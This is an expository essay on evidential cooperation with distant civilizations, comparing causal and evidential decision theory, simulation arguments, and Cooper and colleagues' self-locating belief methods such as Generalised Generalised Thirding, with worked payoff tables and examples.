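Several physical theories imply that many civilizations exist out of reach. Space may be infinite, which the cosmologist Max Tegmark described in 2003 as the simplest and most popular model. The universe may go through endless cycles of expansion and collapse, or it may constantly split into branches, as Hugh Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics holds. Any one of these would be enough. Oesterheld adds that someone who gives a large universe a probability of only 50% should still act mostly as though it exists, because her decision is evidence about far more agents if it does. But someone who wants to raise the average welfare of all beings has more influence in a small universe, and so has reason to act as though the universe is small.

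Agents with different goals can gain from cooperating because each goal has diminishing returns. In one of Oesterheld's examples, an agent cares only about reducing suffering, but little suffering remains in her world. She can add 1 unit to her own goal, or 100 units to the goals of agents elsewhere who also value art, science and happy lives. A distant agent cares mainly about art, but her world already has plenty of it and a great deal of suffering. Each could do far more for the other's goal than for her own. The argument doesn't apply to people who care only about their own planet, because distant agents can't do anything for them.

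It also doesn't apply if good reasoners all end up with the same values, because they would then have nothing to exchange. Oesterheld replies that decision theory is about how to achieve goals, not which goals to have. He points out that the writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik have quite different values, though they agree that non-causal considerations matter.

To work out how much weight others' goals deserve, he imagines n civilizations that always decide alike. Each can either gain b units for its own goals or provide B units to each of k others, chosen at random. If all of them help, each helper benefits any given civilization with probability k/n, so each civilization expects n × (k/n) × B = kB. Helping is therefore better whenever kB > b, and a civilization's own goals get no special priority. In the running example, a civilization would give up 2 units of its own whenever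 it could provide 3 to one other. This is the evidential rule dG > c with d = 1.

### A model of the compromise

Real civilizations would have different resources and options, so it isn't obvious what cooperating means for each of them or which of their actions correspond. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats this as a bargaining problem, although nobody actually bargains. Treutlein argues that if a solution follows from a few simple axioms, other reasoners would probably find it too.

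In Treutlein's introductory example, two players live in separate universes. Alice has 10 units of some resource and Bob has 5. Each unit spent on Alice's goals adds 1 to her utility. Spending on Bob's goals has diminishing returns within each universe, so x units add √(2x) to his utility. If both players spend everything on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, about 3.16. The first unit Alice spent on Bob's goals would add 1.41 to his utility, far more than his own last unit does. Under the compromise Treutlein favours, each player spends 1.85 units on Bob's goals and the rest on Alice's, which gives Alice 11.3 and Bob 3.85.

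The two spend the same amount on Bob because, if each extra unit of his utility meant giving up more of Alice's utility in her universe than in his, they could shift some of the spending on Bob to his universe and both gain. Treutlein proves more generally that, when players' options vary smoothly and utilities add up across universes, a compromise is Pareto optimal only if everyone maximises the same weighted sum of all the players' utilities.

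Choosing the weights is harder. Oesterheld had suggested rescaling utilities so that each has the same variance, then adding them up. Treutlein gives an example in which this goes wrong. Player 1 can spare player 2 a loss of 3 by losing 1 herself, and player 2 can do nothing for her in return. Maximising the rescaled sum requires player 1 to take the loss, so she would do better to stay out. Treutlein prefers the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would have without a compromise, and so never leaves anyone worse off.

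In the full model, a civilization doesn't know who the others are, but it has beliefs about how common each type is, where a type is a combination of goals and circumstances. When there are very many civilizations, how one uses its own resources contributes negligibly to how well its goals are met. The main losses come from the other civilizations that share its goals and also compromise, and the gains come from civilizations with different goals. It weights both by how common it believes each type to be.

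The gains from compromise depend heavily on these beliefs. Suppose two types have equal resources and square-root returns, and each believes that a fraction q of all civilizations belongs to the other. Both gain 41% from the best even-handed compromise if q is 1/2, but only 5% if q is 1/4 and 0.6% if q is 1/10. As q falls, each type devotes less to the other and expects less from it, so the gains shrink roughly with the square of q. Treutlein finds that they shrink more slowly when returns are logarithmic. Reduced gains are likely in practice, because a civilization is itself one example of its type and so has some reason to think that type is common.

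Treutlein uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's idea of a dependency equilibrium to show that such a compromise can be rational without any contact. A dependency equilibrium is a set of joint probabilities for all the players' acts under which each player's act has the highest expected payoff, given what that act indicates about the others. For example, mutual cooperation can be a dependency equilibrium between two players who almost certainly act alike. He proves that an outcome is a dependency equilibrium if it is better for everyone than one in which each player pursues her own goals. But mutual defection by players who choose independently is also a dependency equilibrium. So the theorem shows that evidential reasoners with the right beliefs about one another would keep to the compromise, but not that they should have those beliefs.

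Treutlein shows that, under the Nash bargaining solution, a group of civilizations can sometimes do better by compromising only among themselves. He also assumes a finite number of civilizations, although he thinks a universe large enough for the argument is most likely infinite. In an infinite universe, the total gain from cooperation may be infinite whatever anyone does, and it is unclear how to compare such totals.

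### How much correlation cooperation needs

With a single partner and the payoffs of the running example, an evidential reasoner needs d > 2/3 to cooperate. Nobody has good grounds for expecting such a close match with an unknown civilization. But the threshold is much lower if her partner can advance her goals far more than cooperating sets them back, as the agents in the suffering and art example can. With c = 2 and G = 300, she needs only d > 1/150, so a partner who matches her choice 50.4% of the time is enough.

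Oesterheld argues that large numbers can make up for weak correlation. Suppose that 99.99% of all civilizations are uncorrelated with ours, and that a billion others are each one percentage point more likely to cooperate if we do. Our cooperation is then evidence that ten million more civilizations cooperate. The number that defect regardless doesn't affect this calculation.

The model shows that some of the additional cooperators come at a cost. If a civilization's cooperation is evidence that others with the same goals cooperate too, then it is evidence that they are spending less on those goals. Suppose that m civilizations have different goals and are each d likelier to cooperate if the reasoner's civilization does, and that s civilizations share its goals and are each e likelier to cooperate. Cooperating is then worth

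mdG − c − sec.

The table uses c = 2 and d = 0.01, and assumes that each partner's cooperation adds the full G to the reasoner's goals.

| Civilizations with different goals (m) | Civilizations with the same goals (s) | Shift for those with the same goals (e) | Value of cooperating, G = 3 | Value of cooperating, G = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | −1.97 | +1 |
| 1,000 | 0 | – | +28 | +2,998 |
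| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 | +8 | +2,978 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.02 | −12 | +2,958 |

When the numbers are large, the reasoner's own sacrifice of 2 hardly matters, and the decision depends on whether mdG is greater than sec. The correlations d and e then affect the decision only through their ratio, so halving both leaves the answer the same. If civilizations with the same goals are as numerous as those with different goals, the reasoner should cooperate only if e is less than 1.5 times d when G = 3, or less than 150 times d when G = 300.

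This comparison may well be unfavourable. Beings who share our goals probably have a similar evolutionary history and similar minds, so they are also more likely to decide as we do. Our decisions would then correlate most strongly with those of civilizations that have nothing to offer us in exchange. The argument therefore depends more on small sacrifices and large benefits than on the number of civilizations.

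Having many civilizations may also fail to make cooperation more worthwhile if each has a fixed amount to give. If every new civilization brings a new set of goals, it adds one more helper but also one more set of goals to help with. This is why n dropped out of the earlier calculation with kB and b. If those civilizations had been only d more likely to help one another, helping would have been worthwhile only if dkB > b, however many of them there were. A large number of civilizations makes up for weak correlation only if many of them share each set of goals, or if one act can benefit a great many sets of goals at once.

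Another worry is that multiplying a tiny probability by a huge number proves too much. Oesterheld compares the situation to a box of a million balls, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue. Just as the box almost certainly contains some blue balls, some civilizations will almost certainly cooperate because of whatever makes their decisions resemble ours. He notes that this requires the other civilizations' decisions to be mostly independent of one another, which they may not be. A 1% shift for each of a billion civilizations could instead mean a 1% chance that all of them think exactly as we do and a 99% chance that none of them does. The expected number of extra cooperators would be the same, but there would probably be none.

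### Whether distant civilizations reason alike

Nobody has measured the correlation, and neither Treutlein nor Oesterheld claims to know it. Treutlein sets aside the question of how to tell whether two agents' decisions depend on each other. Oesterheld suspects that no simple principle answers it, but thinks people judge such dependence well in everyday life. If Anna hurts her right arm and bandages it to stop the bleeding, nobody concludes that people in general will bandage their right arms. An act is evidence only about agents who have the same reasons for acting. So a civilization that cooperates because of the argument for evidential cooperation learns something only about civilizations that take such arguments seriously.

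The number of agents who cooperate with others like themselves depends partly on evolution. Oesterheld describes a planet where near-copies of agents regularly appear, play prisoner's dilemmas with one another, and multiply in proportion to their winnings. Agents who cooperate with partners like themselves and defect against the rest would outcompete agents who always defect. Earth resembles this planet to some extent, since children share their parents' genes and upbringing.

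But he also gives reasons to doubt that evolution makes such reasoners common. Natural selection can produce animals that cooperate with their relatives without reasoning about correlation. People also meet repeatedly, so they can reward and punish one another, which gives even selfish causal reasoners a motive to cooperate. And an animal that benefited distant beings with similar minds would not leave more descendants on its own planet by doing so. Most people don't seem to reason this way, and Oesterheld takes that as evidence that the pressure to do so is weak.

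The experimental evidence is mixed. In one set of prisoner's dilemmas that Oesterheld discusses, 97% of players defected when told that their partner had defected, and 84% when told that their partner had cooperated, but only 63% defected when told nothing. We would expect this if some people treat their own choice as evidence about their partner's, since that evidence is useless once they know what the partner did. The usual explanation is that people get confused when they have to reason through both possibilities. Either way, the players were humans with small stakes, so the results are weak evidence about minds that evolved elsewhere.

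Distance does protect the correlation in one respect, because no news of others' choices can arrive from a civilization beyond the reach of any signal. People on Earth often know so much about one another that their own choices add little evidence about what others will do. Oesterheld gives the example of a postal worker who is excellent at predicting the answers to Hofstadter's letters and tells a player that eighteen of the other nineteen will defect.

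A civilization's cooperation might be evidence that others defect. Oesterheld thinks this unlikely, since few minds would evolve to do the opposite of what their own reasoning recommends, and he adds a mathematical limit. If cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0, the variance of the total number of cooperators can't be negative, so the average covariance between pairs of n agents can't be lower than −1/(4(n − 1)). For a million agents, that is about −0.00000025, while the highest possible value is +0.25. This rules out strong negative correlation on average across a large population, but one particular civilization's choice could still be strongly negatively correlated with the others'. The limit also doesn't show that the positive correlation is large.

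Treutlein raises the more basic problem that d may not be a fixed quantity that a civilization can estimate before it decides. To predict what similar reasoners will do if it cooperates, a civilization has to predict how they reason about civilizations like itself, while they do the same. Its own policy for responding to others may affect the answer, so it is partly making its choice while estimating the probabilities. Max Daniel, commenting on a draft, connected this problem to his own doubts about whether the idea has practical implications for humans. The problem is smallest when the act is simple and nearly everyone faces the same one, as in Hofstadter's game, but civilizations with different goals and resources are in a very different situation.

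### What a causal reasoner makes of it

A civilization that follows this argument reasons about the others statistically, estimating which goals are common, what others could do for its own goals, and how often they accept arguments like this one. It can do this without simulating any particular civilization's deliberation, and the others reason about us in the same general way. No instance of the reasoner exists inside anyone else's decision process, so p is 0 and cooperating is worth −c to a causal reasoner. In the second row of the table, with G = 300, cooperating is worth +2,998 to an evidential reasoner and −2 to a causal reasoner. Adding more civilizations or increasing G doesn't change the causal reasoner's figure.

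Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, reaches the same conclusion about separate agents who never interact. He writes that causal reasoners "will not cooperate with anyone in these types of situations", because their decisions aren't causally connected. He adds that cooperating with causal reasoners would be foolish, since they wouldn't cooperate in return.

Armstrong illustrates the problem with a magical brand that forces its bearers to cooperate with one another. A causal reasoner who is already separated from the others has no reason to accept the brand, but if the agents had a common ancestor, that ancestor would want all of them to have it. No such brand exists, so he looks for beliefs that could do the same job. He calls a belief about how two agents' decisions are linked "self-confirming" if it comes true whenever both agents hold it. In the prisoner's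 dilemma, "We will decide alike" is self-confirming because two agents who believe it will both cooperate, while "We will decide differently" is not, because two agents who believe it will both defect. But he notes that causal reasoners' own assumption, that the agents decide independently, can be seen as self-confirming too. The test therefore gives a causal reasoner no reason to give up her assumption, though she would be better off if everyone did.

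Committing in advance doesn't help much either. A causal reasoner can gain by binding herself before a partner reads her code or, as Oesterheld points out, before someone copies her, because the copies will inherit the commitment. Distant civilizations don't descend from her future self, so they inherit nothing. There is a partial exception if Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, since new branches containing near-copies of her would constantly appear and inherit a commitment she makes now. But these near-copies would start out with the same goals, so they would have much less to trade than civilizations that developed separately.

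Someone who favours CDT but isn't certain of it might cooperate anyway. Both authors mention the argument that if the universe is large enough, even a small credence in EDT should be enough to justify cooperating. With the figures above, cooperating gains 2,998 if EDT is right and loses 2 if CDT is right, so a credence in EDT of more than 1 in 1,500 would be enough. This assumes that gains according to one theory can be compared with losses according to another, which many causal theorists will deny. It would also mean following whichever theory has the largest stakes, however improbable that theory is. And it gives the causal theorist a reason to cooperate only as a hedge against CDT being wrong.

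### The chance that a distant civilization simulates us

A causal reasoner might still suspect that she lives in a simulation run by a distant civilization. This requires no signal between the civilizations. An advanced civilization could simulate whole planets and their inhabitants to learn what beings elsewhere are likely to do, without knowing that Earth exists. If it then promotes the goals of simulated beings who cooperate, and the reasoner is simulated, her choice to cooperate causes it to promote her goals.

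A simulated reasoner must care about the real one's payoff, and this requirement is easier to meet here than in Newcomb's problem. Someone who wants less suffering anywhere in the universe benefits when a distant civilization reduces suffering, whether or not she is simulated. Because G can be large, a low credence p is enough. The causal rule is to cooperate if p > c/(c + G), so with c = 2 and G = 300, she should cooperate if p is above 1/151, or about 0.7%.

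Her credence that she is simulated should depend on how many such simulations there are. Suppose that for every real civilization in a position like hers, there are S simulated ones, each of which determines what some civilization does. Her credence is then S/(1 + S), as it was for a thirder whose partner simulated only some of the time, so she should cooperate if S > c/G. This requires more than one simulated civilization for every 150 real ones if G = 300, and more than two for every three if G = 3.

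Running the same simulation many times raises her credence that she is in one, but it doesn't strengthen her reason to cooperate. Suppose a fraction f of civilizations simulate one like hers r times each, and each run contributes equally to what they do. Then S is fr, but any one run brings about only G/r. The expected gain is proportional to fr × G/r = fG, so she should cooperate if fG > c, whatever r is. Her reason to cooperate therefore depends on how many civilizations run simulations of this kind and act on them.

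Most simulations might be of no use to her. A civilization could simulate others to study their history, or for entertainment, and never act on what the simulated beings choose. Oesterheld remarks that simulators can affect the beings they simulate however they like, while those beings can do little to affect the simulators except through how the simulation turns out. She needs simulators who are interested in this particular choice and will reward it by promoting her goals. Nobody has any evidence about how common such simulators are, and 1 in 150 may be too many to expect.

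She also has to know what they want. In a very large universe, some simulators may reward beings for promoting art and others for destroying it. If the two kinds are equally common, their incentives cancel out, however likely it is that she is simulated. Pascal's wager has the same problem if there could be several gods who reward different faiths. Evidential cooperation also requires guesses about alien goals, but Oesterheld points out that its supporters can use the variety of human values as evidence of those goals, and that they have no more reason to think their own goals common than anyone else's. Human values are a much poorer guide to what simulators reward, because a civilization that simulates others to decide how to treat them may be quite unusual.

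### Whom each argument favours

Evidential cooperation doesn't require the beneficiary to return the favour. Oesterheld shows this with a long list of players who don't know their positions. Each can either take $5 or give $2 each to at least three players further down the list, so nobody can repay a benefactor. But if all the players decide alike, a typical player receives about $6 or more when everyone gives, compared with $5 when everyone takes. An evidential reasoner therefore helps people who can do nothing for her, since her giving is evidence that those who can help her will give too.

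This reasoning can fail if players learn their positions. The top player knows that nobody can help her, so she takes the $5. The second player foresees this and does the same, then the third, and so on down the list. A civilization that knew it was the most powerful in existence would be in the top player's position.

Oesterheld would exclude only agents who don't cooperate on these grounds at all, since excluding them gives other cooperators no reason to exclude us. Causal reasoners are among those who lose out, as in Armstrong's remark. In general, the more strongly an agent's decisions correlate with ours, the more we gain from including it.

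A causal reasoner who thinks she may be simulated has a different and much shorter list. The table assumes that she considers this likely enough to act on, and that the evidential reasoner thinks the correlations are strong enough.

| Distant civilization | Does an evidential reasoner have reason to promote its goals? | Does a causal reasoner? |
|---|---|---|
| Simulates civilizations like ours and rewards those that promote its goals | Yes | Yes |
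| Reasons as we do and could help us, but simulates nobody | Yes | No |
| Reasons as we do, but could never help us | Yes, because others who can help us face the same choice | No |
| Doesn't cooperate on evidential grounds and simulates nobody | No | No |

The evidential reasoner also counts the simulators in the first row, because their actions depend on a simulated decision that matches her own. If simulators turn out to be rare, the causal reasoner has no evidential reason to fall back on.

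The difference could matter to a weaker civilization. Oesterheld imagines a leader whose advisers recommend destroying a newly discovered neighbour for its resources. The neighbour is far less advanced and can't fight back. The leader doesn't know whether a more powerful civilization will one day discover hers. If she reasons evidentially, she has reason to spare the neighbour, because doing so is evidence that stronger civilizations spare weaker ones, including her own. Causal reasoning gives her no such reason, because the neighbour can't simulate her and nothing she does to it will change how a stronger civilization behaves. A causal reasoner who cares only about her own people will spare the neighbour only if she thinks it likely enough that someone is simulating her and would reward her for it, or if a more ordinary consequence, such as later retaliation, makes the attack a mistake.

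## Extending self-locating beliefs to partners who run no simulation

A causal reasoner cooperates with a partner who simulates her because she might be the simulation. With a twin, a proof-based partner or a distant civilization, her credence that she is a simulation has so far been 0, because nobody simulates her. Cooper and colleagues, whose paper on self-locating beliefs supplied the payoffs of the running example, ask whether it has to be 0. They look for reasonable beliefs about who one might be that would lead CDT to the ex ante optimal policy (the one with the highest expected payoff, judged before the situation arises) even if no partner runs a simulation.

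Cooper and colleagues start from a version of Newcomb's problem in which the Predictor never simulates the chooser, but its prediction always matches her choice. They suggest that she should perhaps still think she might be an entity in the Predictor's mind, because whether an agent identifies with something ought to depend only on how that thing behaves or functions, and the prediction behaves exactly as she does. They spend most of the paper working out which beliefs this would require and whether those beliefs lead to the right choices.

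### Dependence functions

The reasoner's policy is her probability p of cooperating (in this section, p no longer stands for her credence that she is a simulation). A dependence function F gives the probability she assigns to her partner cooperating if her policy is p.

| Partner | F(p) |
|---|---|
| Exact copy | p |
| Twin who matches her nine times in ten | 0.1 + 0.8p |
| Someone who simulates her twice and cooperates if both simulations do | p² |
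| FairBot with a large budget and access to her code | 1 if p = 1, otherwise 0 |

The function leaves out the reason for the dependence. A partner who simulates the reasoner once and then does the opposite one time in ten has the same F as the twin in the second row.

In the running example, cooperating with probability p lowers the reasoner's expected payoff by 2p, and the partner's cooperation raises it by 3F(p), so her ex ante expected payoff is 2 − 2p + 3F(p). With an exact copy this is 2 + p, so the best policy is to cooperate for certain. Ex ante expected payoff is an evidential standard because it counts whatever varies with her policy, including things she doesn't cause. Cooper and colleagues are therefore asking whether CDT can meet an evidential standard through a change of beliefs alone.

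### Thirding and ratifiable policies

Thirders count instances of the reasoner, as in the case of the Predictor who tosses a coin. Generalised Thirding extends this to any problem by making the reasoner's credence that she is in a given position proportional to the expected number of her instances in that position.

The value of an act can depend on what the other instances do, so a causal reasoner also needs expectations about what they will do. Cooper and colleagues call a policy ratifiable if a reasoner who expects every instance to follow it would find no act with a higher causal value than those it prescribes. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997 that, if all the dependence comes from exact copies, the ex ante optimal policy is always ratifiable for a causal reasoner who accepts Generalised Thirding.

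The proof considers what happens when every instance becomes very slightly more likely to cooperate. The expected payoff changes by the sum of the changes that each instance causes on its own. A thirder weights the instances by how many she expects, so the causal value she calculates for cooperating is that sum divided by the total number of instances, which always has the same sign as the sum. No small change improves on the ex ante optimal policy, so she has no causal reason to deviate from it.

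If a partner runs two simulations and cooperates only if both cooperate, a thirder gives credence 2/3 to being a simulation. A simulation's choice matters only if the other simulation cooperates, which happens with probability p. Cooperating is therefore worth (2/3) × 3p − (1/3) × 2 = 2p − 2/3 more than defecting, which is positive above p = 1/3 and negative below it. Always cooperating and always defecting are both ratifiable, and they yield 3 and 2 respectively. Cooperating exactly a third of the time is also ratifiable, because both acts then look equally good, but it yields only 1.67, the lowest of any policy.

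According to *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), the ratifiable policies of a causal thirder are exactly the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points of the payoff maximisation problem, which are roughly the policies from which the payoff doesn't slope upwards in any available direction. A causal thirder can therefore be content with a poor policy, even one at the bottom of a dip in the payoff, because the slope there is zero. The paper also proves that finding the best ratifiable policy is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

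For halfers, the best policy is not even guaranteed to be ratifiable. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) traces this to halfers giving too little weight to awakenings that occur alongside many others, in games whose payoffs add up across awakenings. For example, with the partner who simulates three times in four and otherwise chooses at random, the ex ante payoff rises with p at a rate of 0.25, but a halfer defects.

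### Imagining simulations that nobody runs

Piccione and Rubinstein's result covers partners who run copies of the reasoner. Cooper and colleagues' simplest extension covers partners who run no copies but whose dependence function is one that a simulating partner could have. The reasoner models such a partner as if it sampled her acts, and applies Generalised Thirding to the model.

This works exactly when the partner's probabilities of cooperating and defecting can both be written as polynomials in p and 1 − p with no negative coefficients. Each term then corresponds to a possible set of simulation results, and its coefficient shows how likely the partner is to respond with that act.

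A smooth function can fail the test. Suppose F(p) = 4p(1 − p), so that the partner certainly cooperates if the reasoner tosses a fair coin and certainly defects if she never randomises. If this partner ran N simulations of a coin-tossing reasoner, all N would defect with probability 1/2^N. The partner would then have to defect, because it would see the same results as when the reasoner always defects. But F(1/2) = 1 requires it to cooperate with certainty.

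Cooper and colleagues illustrate their methods with identical twins, Dorothea and Theodora, whom the police have caught robbing a bank. Dorothea chooses once. Theodora takes a sleeping drug that prevents new memories, and she wakes and chooses twice. If she defects on either occasion, Dorothea gets the payoff for facing a defector, so Dorothea benefits only if Theodora cooperates both times. Dorothea thinks that each of Theodora's choices depends on her own policy in this way:

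F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

This has a negative coefficient, but it equals

(1/6)(1 − p)³ + (1/2)p(1 − p)² + (5/2)p²(1 − p) + (5/6)p³,

which has none. The rewritten form describes someone who simulates Dorothea three times, follows the majority with probability 5/6, and does the opposite with probability 1/6. Theodora does nothing of the kind, but Dorothea can reason as though she did.

1. Two awakenings with three imagined simulations each make six simulations, and there is one real Dorothea. Her credence that she is a simulation is 6/7.
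2. If she is real, cooperating costs her 2.
3. If she is a simulation, her choice matters only if the other two simulations at that awakening disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). It then raises Theodora's probability of cooperating from 1/6 to 5/6. Theodora must also cooperate at her other awakening, which has probability F(p). The expected gain is 3 × (2/3) × 2p(1 − p) × F(p), or 4p(1 − p)F(p).
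4. Cooperating is therefore worth (6/7) × 4p(1 − p)F(p) − 2/7.

This is 0 at p ≈ 0.36 and p ≈ 0.88. It is negative at p = 0 and p = 1, because when all three simulations are certain to agree, none of them has any influence. The ex ante payoff is 2 − 2p + 3F(p)², since both of Theodora's choices count.

| Dorothea's policy | Ex ante payoff | Ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 2.08 | Yes |
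| Cooperate 36% of the time | 1.68 | Yes |
| Cooperate 88% of the time | 2.19 | Yes |
| Always cooperate | 2.08 | No |

The imagined simulations thus make the best policy acceptable to a causal reasoner, who would otherwise defect. But they also leave defection acceptable, along with the worst policy, which is to cooperate 36% of the time. If Dorothea expects to cooperate slightly more often than that, cooperating looks better and she moves towards 88%, and if she expects to cooperate slightly less often, she moves towards defecting.

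### Approximate and local models

In a variation on the story, Dorothea takes a drug that confuses her with probability 0.2 and makes her choose at random. If her policy is p, she really cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. She thinks that Theodora will cooperate on both awakenings with this same probability, so each of Theodora's choices has

F(p) = √(0.8p + 0.1).

Dorothea's ex ante payoff is now 2.1 + 0.8p, and the best policy is to cooperate with certainty. But a square root isn't a polynomial, so no finite number of simulations reproduces F exactly.

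Cooper and colleagues offer two ways round this. In the first, Dorothea approximates the problem by imagining that Theodora runs N simulations at each awakening, counts the fraction that cooperate, and applies F to that fraction. Cooper and colleagues prove that if F is continuous, meaning that it never jumps, then as N grows the model approaches the true F and the best policy in the model approaches the best policy in the real problem. With N simulations, cooperating is worth roughly 0.8/(2N + 1) to Dorothea. This value shrinks towards 0 but stays positive, so for large enough N cooperating is the only ratifiable policy.

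The choice of approximations matters, however. Cooper and colleagues show that ripples too small to affect an approximation's accuracy can still be steep enough to create new ratifiable policies. In one of their examples, every policy is the limit of ratifiable policies for some sequence of such approximations. The ex ante optimal policy has the advantage that ratifiable policies approach it in every sequence.

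The other way around the problem is to model the partner only near the policy that the reasoner expects to follow. CDT compares single acts while holding the rest of the policy fixed, so only the way F changes when p changes slightly matters. Suppose Dorothea expects to cooperate for certain. She can imagine that Theodora runs one simulation at each awakening, then cooperates with probability 0.949 if the simulation cooperates and 0.527 if it defects. This model gives the right probability and slope at p = 1 but is wrong further away. Under this model, her credence that she is a simulation is 2/3, and cooperating is worth (2/3) × 1.2 − (1/3) × 1.6, or about +0.27. Such a model exists wherever F is differentiable.

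A reasoner who expected to follow a different policy would imagine different simulations, and perhaps a different number of them. Her policy doesn't cause Theodora to run more or fewer, but Cooper and colleagues say the simulations depend on it evidentially, which is an unusual view of simulations for a causal theorist.

### Generalised Generalised Thirding

Their last method, Generalised Generalised Thirding (GGT), needs no imagined simulations. It gives a weight and a translation rule to every party whose behaviour depends on the reasoner, including the reasoner herself. The translation rule gives the party's probability of cooperating if the reasoner were that party and cooperated, and its probability of cooperating if she were that party and defected. The weight is how fast the party's policy moves towards the translated act as the reasoner's own policy moves towards the original act.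 Her credence that she is a given party is proportional to the party's weight times the expected number of its decisions.

The twin who matches the reasoner with reliability R makes a simple example. Both women can have weight 1, so the reasoner's credence that she is the twin is 1/2. If she is the twin and cooperates, the twin cooperates with probability R. If she defects, the twin cooperates with probability 1 − R. Cooperating is therefore worth

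(1/2) × 3(2R − 1) − (1/2) × 2.

This is half the value of cooperating for an evidential reasoner, so it changes sign at the same reliability, 5/6. When a partner agrees with a causal reasoner 99.9% of the time without simulating her, GGT raises the value she assigns to cooperating from −2 to about +0.50.

Cooper and colleagues prove that for differentiable dependence functions a policy is ratifiable under GGT exactly when the ex ante payoff doesn't slope upwards from it in any available direction. The ex ante optimal policy always passes this test, as it did with real copies, but the worst policy also passes if the slope there is zero.

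For the drugged Dorothea, GGT gives each of Theodora's two decisions a weight of 2 and Dorothea's one decision a weight of 0.8. Dorothea's credence that she is Theodora is then 4/4.8 = 5/6, and her credence that she is Dorothea is 1/6. If she is Theodora, cooperating raises the probability that both awakenings cooperate by 0.2, which is worth 0.6. If she is Dorothea, she loses 2 by cooperating. Her expected gain from cooperating is therefore (5/6) × 0.6 − (1/6) × 2 = 1/6.

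The weight of 0.8 seems to be a mistake because, under the paper's own definition, it fits the drugged Dorothea's behaviour only if p is 1/2. A weight of 1 fits for every p. Using it changes the credences to 4/5 and 1/5 and the gain to 0.16, but the verdict stays the same.

| Method, at p = 1 | Credence that she is Theodora or a simulation | Value of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| One imagined simulation per awakening | 2/3 | +0.27 |
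| GGT with a weight of 1 for Dorothea | 4/5 | +0.16 |
| GGT with a weight of 0.8 for Dorothea | 5/6 | +0.17 |
| 100 imagined simulations per awakening | 200/201 | about +0.004 |

Each value is 0.8 divided by the total weight of all the decisions, where 0.8 is the rate at which Dorothea's ex ante payoff rises with p. Changing the weights therefore never changes the sign.

The weights usually match a number of simulations, but not always. Cooper and colleagues construct a partner with F(p) = 16p⁴/(1 + 16p⁴), which has a value of 1/2 and a slope of 2 at p = 1/2. GGT can give this partner a weight of 2. No model with an average of two simulations or fewer can match that slope at p = 1/2, because each of two simulations would have to settle the partner's choice whatever the other one did. So a GGT credence isn't always a count of instances, even imagined ones.

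### Dependence that jumps

All these methods require F to be at least continuous. Cooper and colleagues use a problem about wine to prove that this isn't just a gap in their techniques. A Demon poisons a bottle of wine if it predicts that an agent will drink it with any positive probability. Drinking good wine is worth 1 to the agent, abstaining 0 and drinking poisoned wine −100. The Demon's dependence function jumps from 0 to 1 when the probability of drinking rises above 0, so the best policy is never to drink.

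Their theorem concerns beliefs that meet two conditions. A theory of self-locating beliefs is faithful if it gives the agent some credence in being each exact copy of itself that has a chance of existing, and holds that the copy is more likely to perform an act if the agent does. A theory is fanciful if it gives credence to situations that have no chance of occurring. GGT is faithful and not fanciful.

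Suppose the agent expects never to drink.

1. She then knows that the Demon leaves the wine alone. If her theory isn't fanciful, she gives no credence to holding a poisoned bottle.
2. If she is the Demon, her choice makes no difference, because the real agent won't drink in either case.
3. If she is the real agent, drinking gains her 1, and a faithful theory gives this some credence.

Drinking therefore has the higher causal value. Never drinking is the only policy that avoids the poison, but it isn't ratifiable, because a causal reasoner who expected to follow it would abandon it.

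She could stick to it under a fanciful theory. She abstains if, when she thinks she is the real agent, she also gives more than 1/101 of her credence to the bottle being poisoned. But she would have to give it that credence while knowing that the Demon hasn't poisoned anything. Cooper and colleagues also show that allowing fanciful beliefs doesn't help in general. They consider parties who round the agent's probability down, say to the nearest hundredth, and then act on the result. Beliefs about one's location mustn't depend on payoffs, so a theory that made the best policy ratifiable in every such problem would have to do so whatever the payoffs. This is possible only if the theory treats both acts as having the same effect. Every policy strictly between 0 and 1 is then ratifiable, so the theory rules out almost nothing.

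FairBot's function also jumps, but at the other end, p = 1. F has no slope there, so the local method and GGT don't apply. Continuous functions can't approximate it closely everywhere either. The general results therefore give no reason to cooperate with FairBot.

The impossibility theorem does not rule out this extension. According to the theorem, some problem defeats every faithful theory that isn't fanciful, but the proof depends on a feature of the wine problem that FairBot lacks. In the wine problem, the agent's choice changes nothing if she is the Demon, whereas cooperating would gain the real reasoner 3 if the reasoner were FairBot. Suppose a theory treats FairBot as a copy of a reasoner who is certain to cooperate, and assigns credence 1/2 to being the real reasoner and 1/2 to being FairBot. Cooperating is then worth (1/2) × 3 − (1/2) × 2 = +0.5, so the best policy is ratifiable,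 and the beliefs are faithful without being fanciful.

A reasoner can also imagine a partner who runs N simulations of the reasoner and cooperates only if the reasoner cooperates in all of them. With 1,000 simulations, a reasoner who cooperates 99% of the time would get cooperation about once in 23,000 attempts, which is close to FairBot's response. Cooperating for certain is ratifiable in each of these models, but so is defecting for certain if N is at least 2. The choice of this sequence of models is also ad hoc, and no theorem guarantees that other sequences would give the same results.

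### Choices that share their randomness

Cooper and colleagues also assume that the parties randomise independently, so once their policies are fixed, one party's coin toss gives no information about another's. Two runs of a program that draw their random numbers from the same seed would violate this assumption.

Their counterexample adapts a scenario that Oesterheld and Conitzer devised in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021) to show CDT agents voluntarily losing money. An agent may pay $1 for one of two boxes or take neither. A Predictor simulates the agent and puts $3 into the box that the simulation doesn't take. If the simulation takes neither, the Predictor picks a box at random.

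If the two instances randomise independently, the best policy is to choose a box by tossing a coin, which finds the $3 half the time and makes an average profit of $0.50. If they can't randomise independently and always take the same box, the agent loses $1 whenever she buys, so the best policy is to take neither. But if she expects to take neither, she has a reason to buy. If she is the simulation, her choice doesn't matter, because the real agent will buy nothing. If she is the real agent, she can pay $1 for a box with an even chance of holding $3, so she buys. Taking neither therefore isn't ratifiable as long as she gives any credence to being real.

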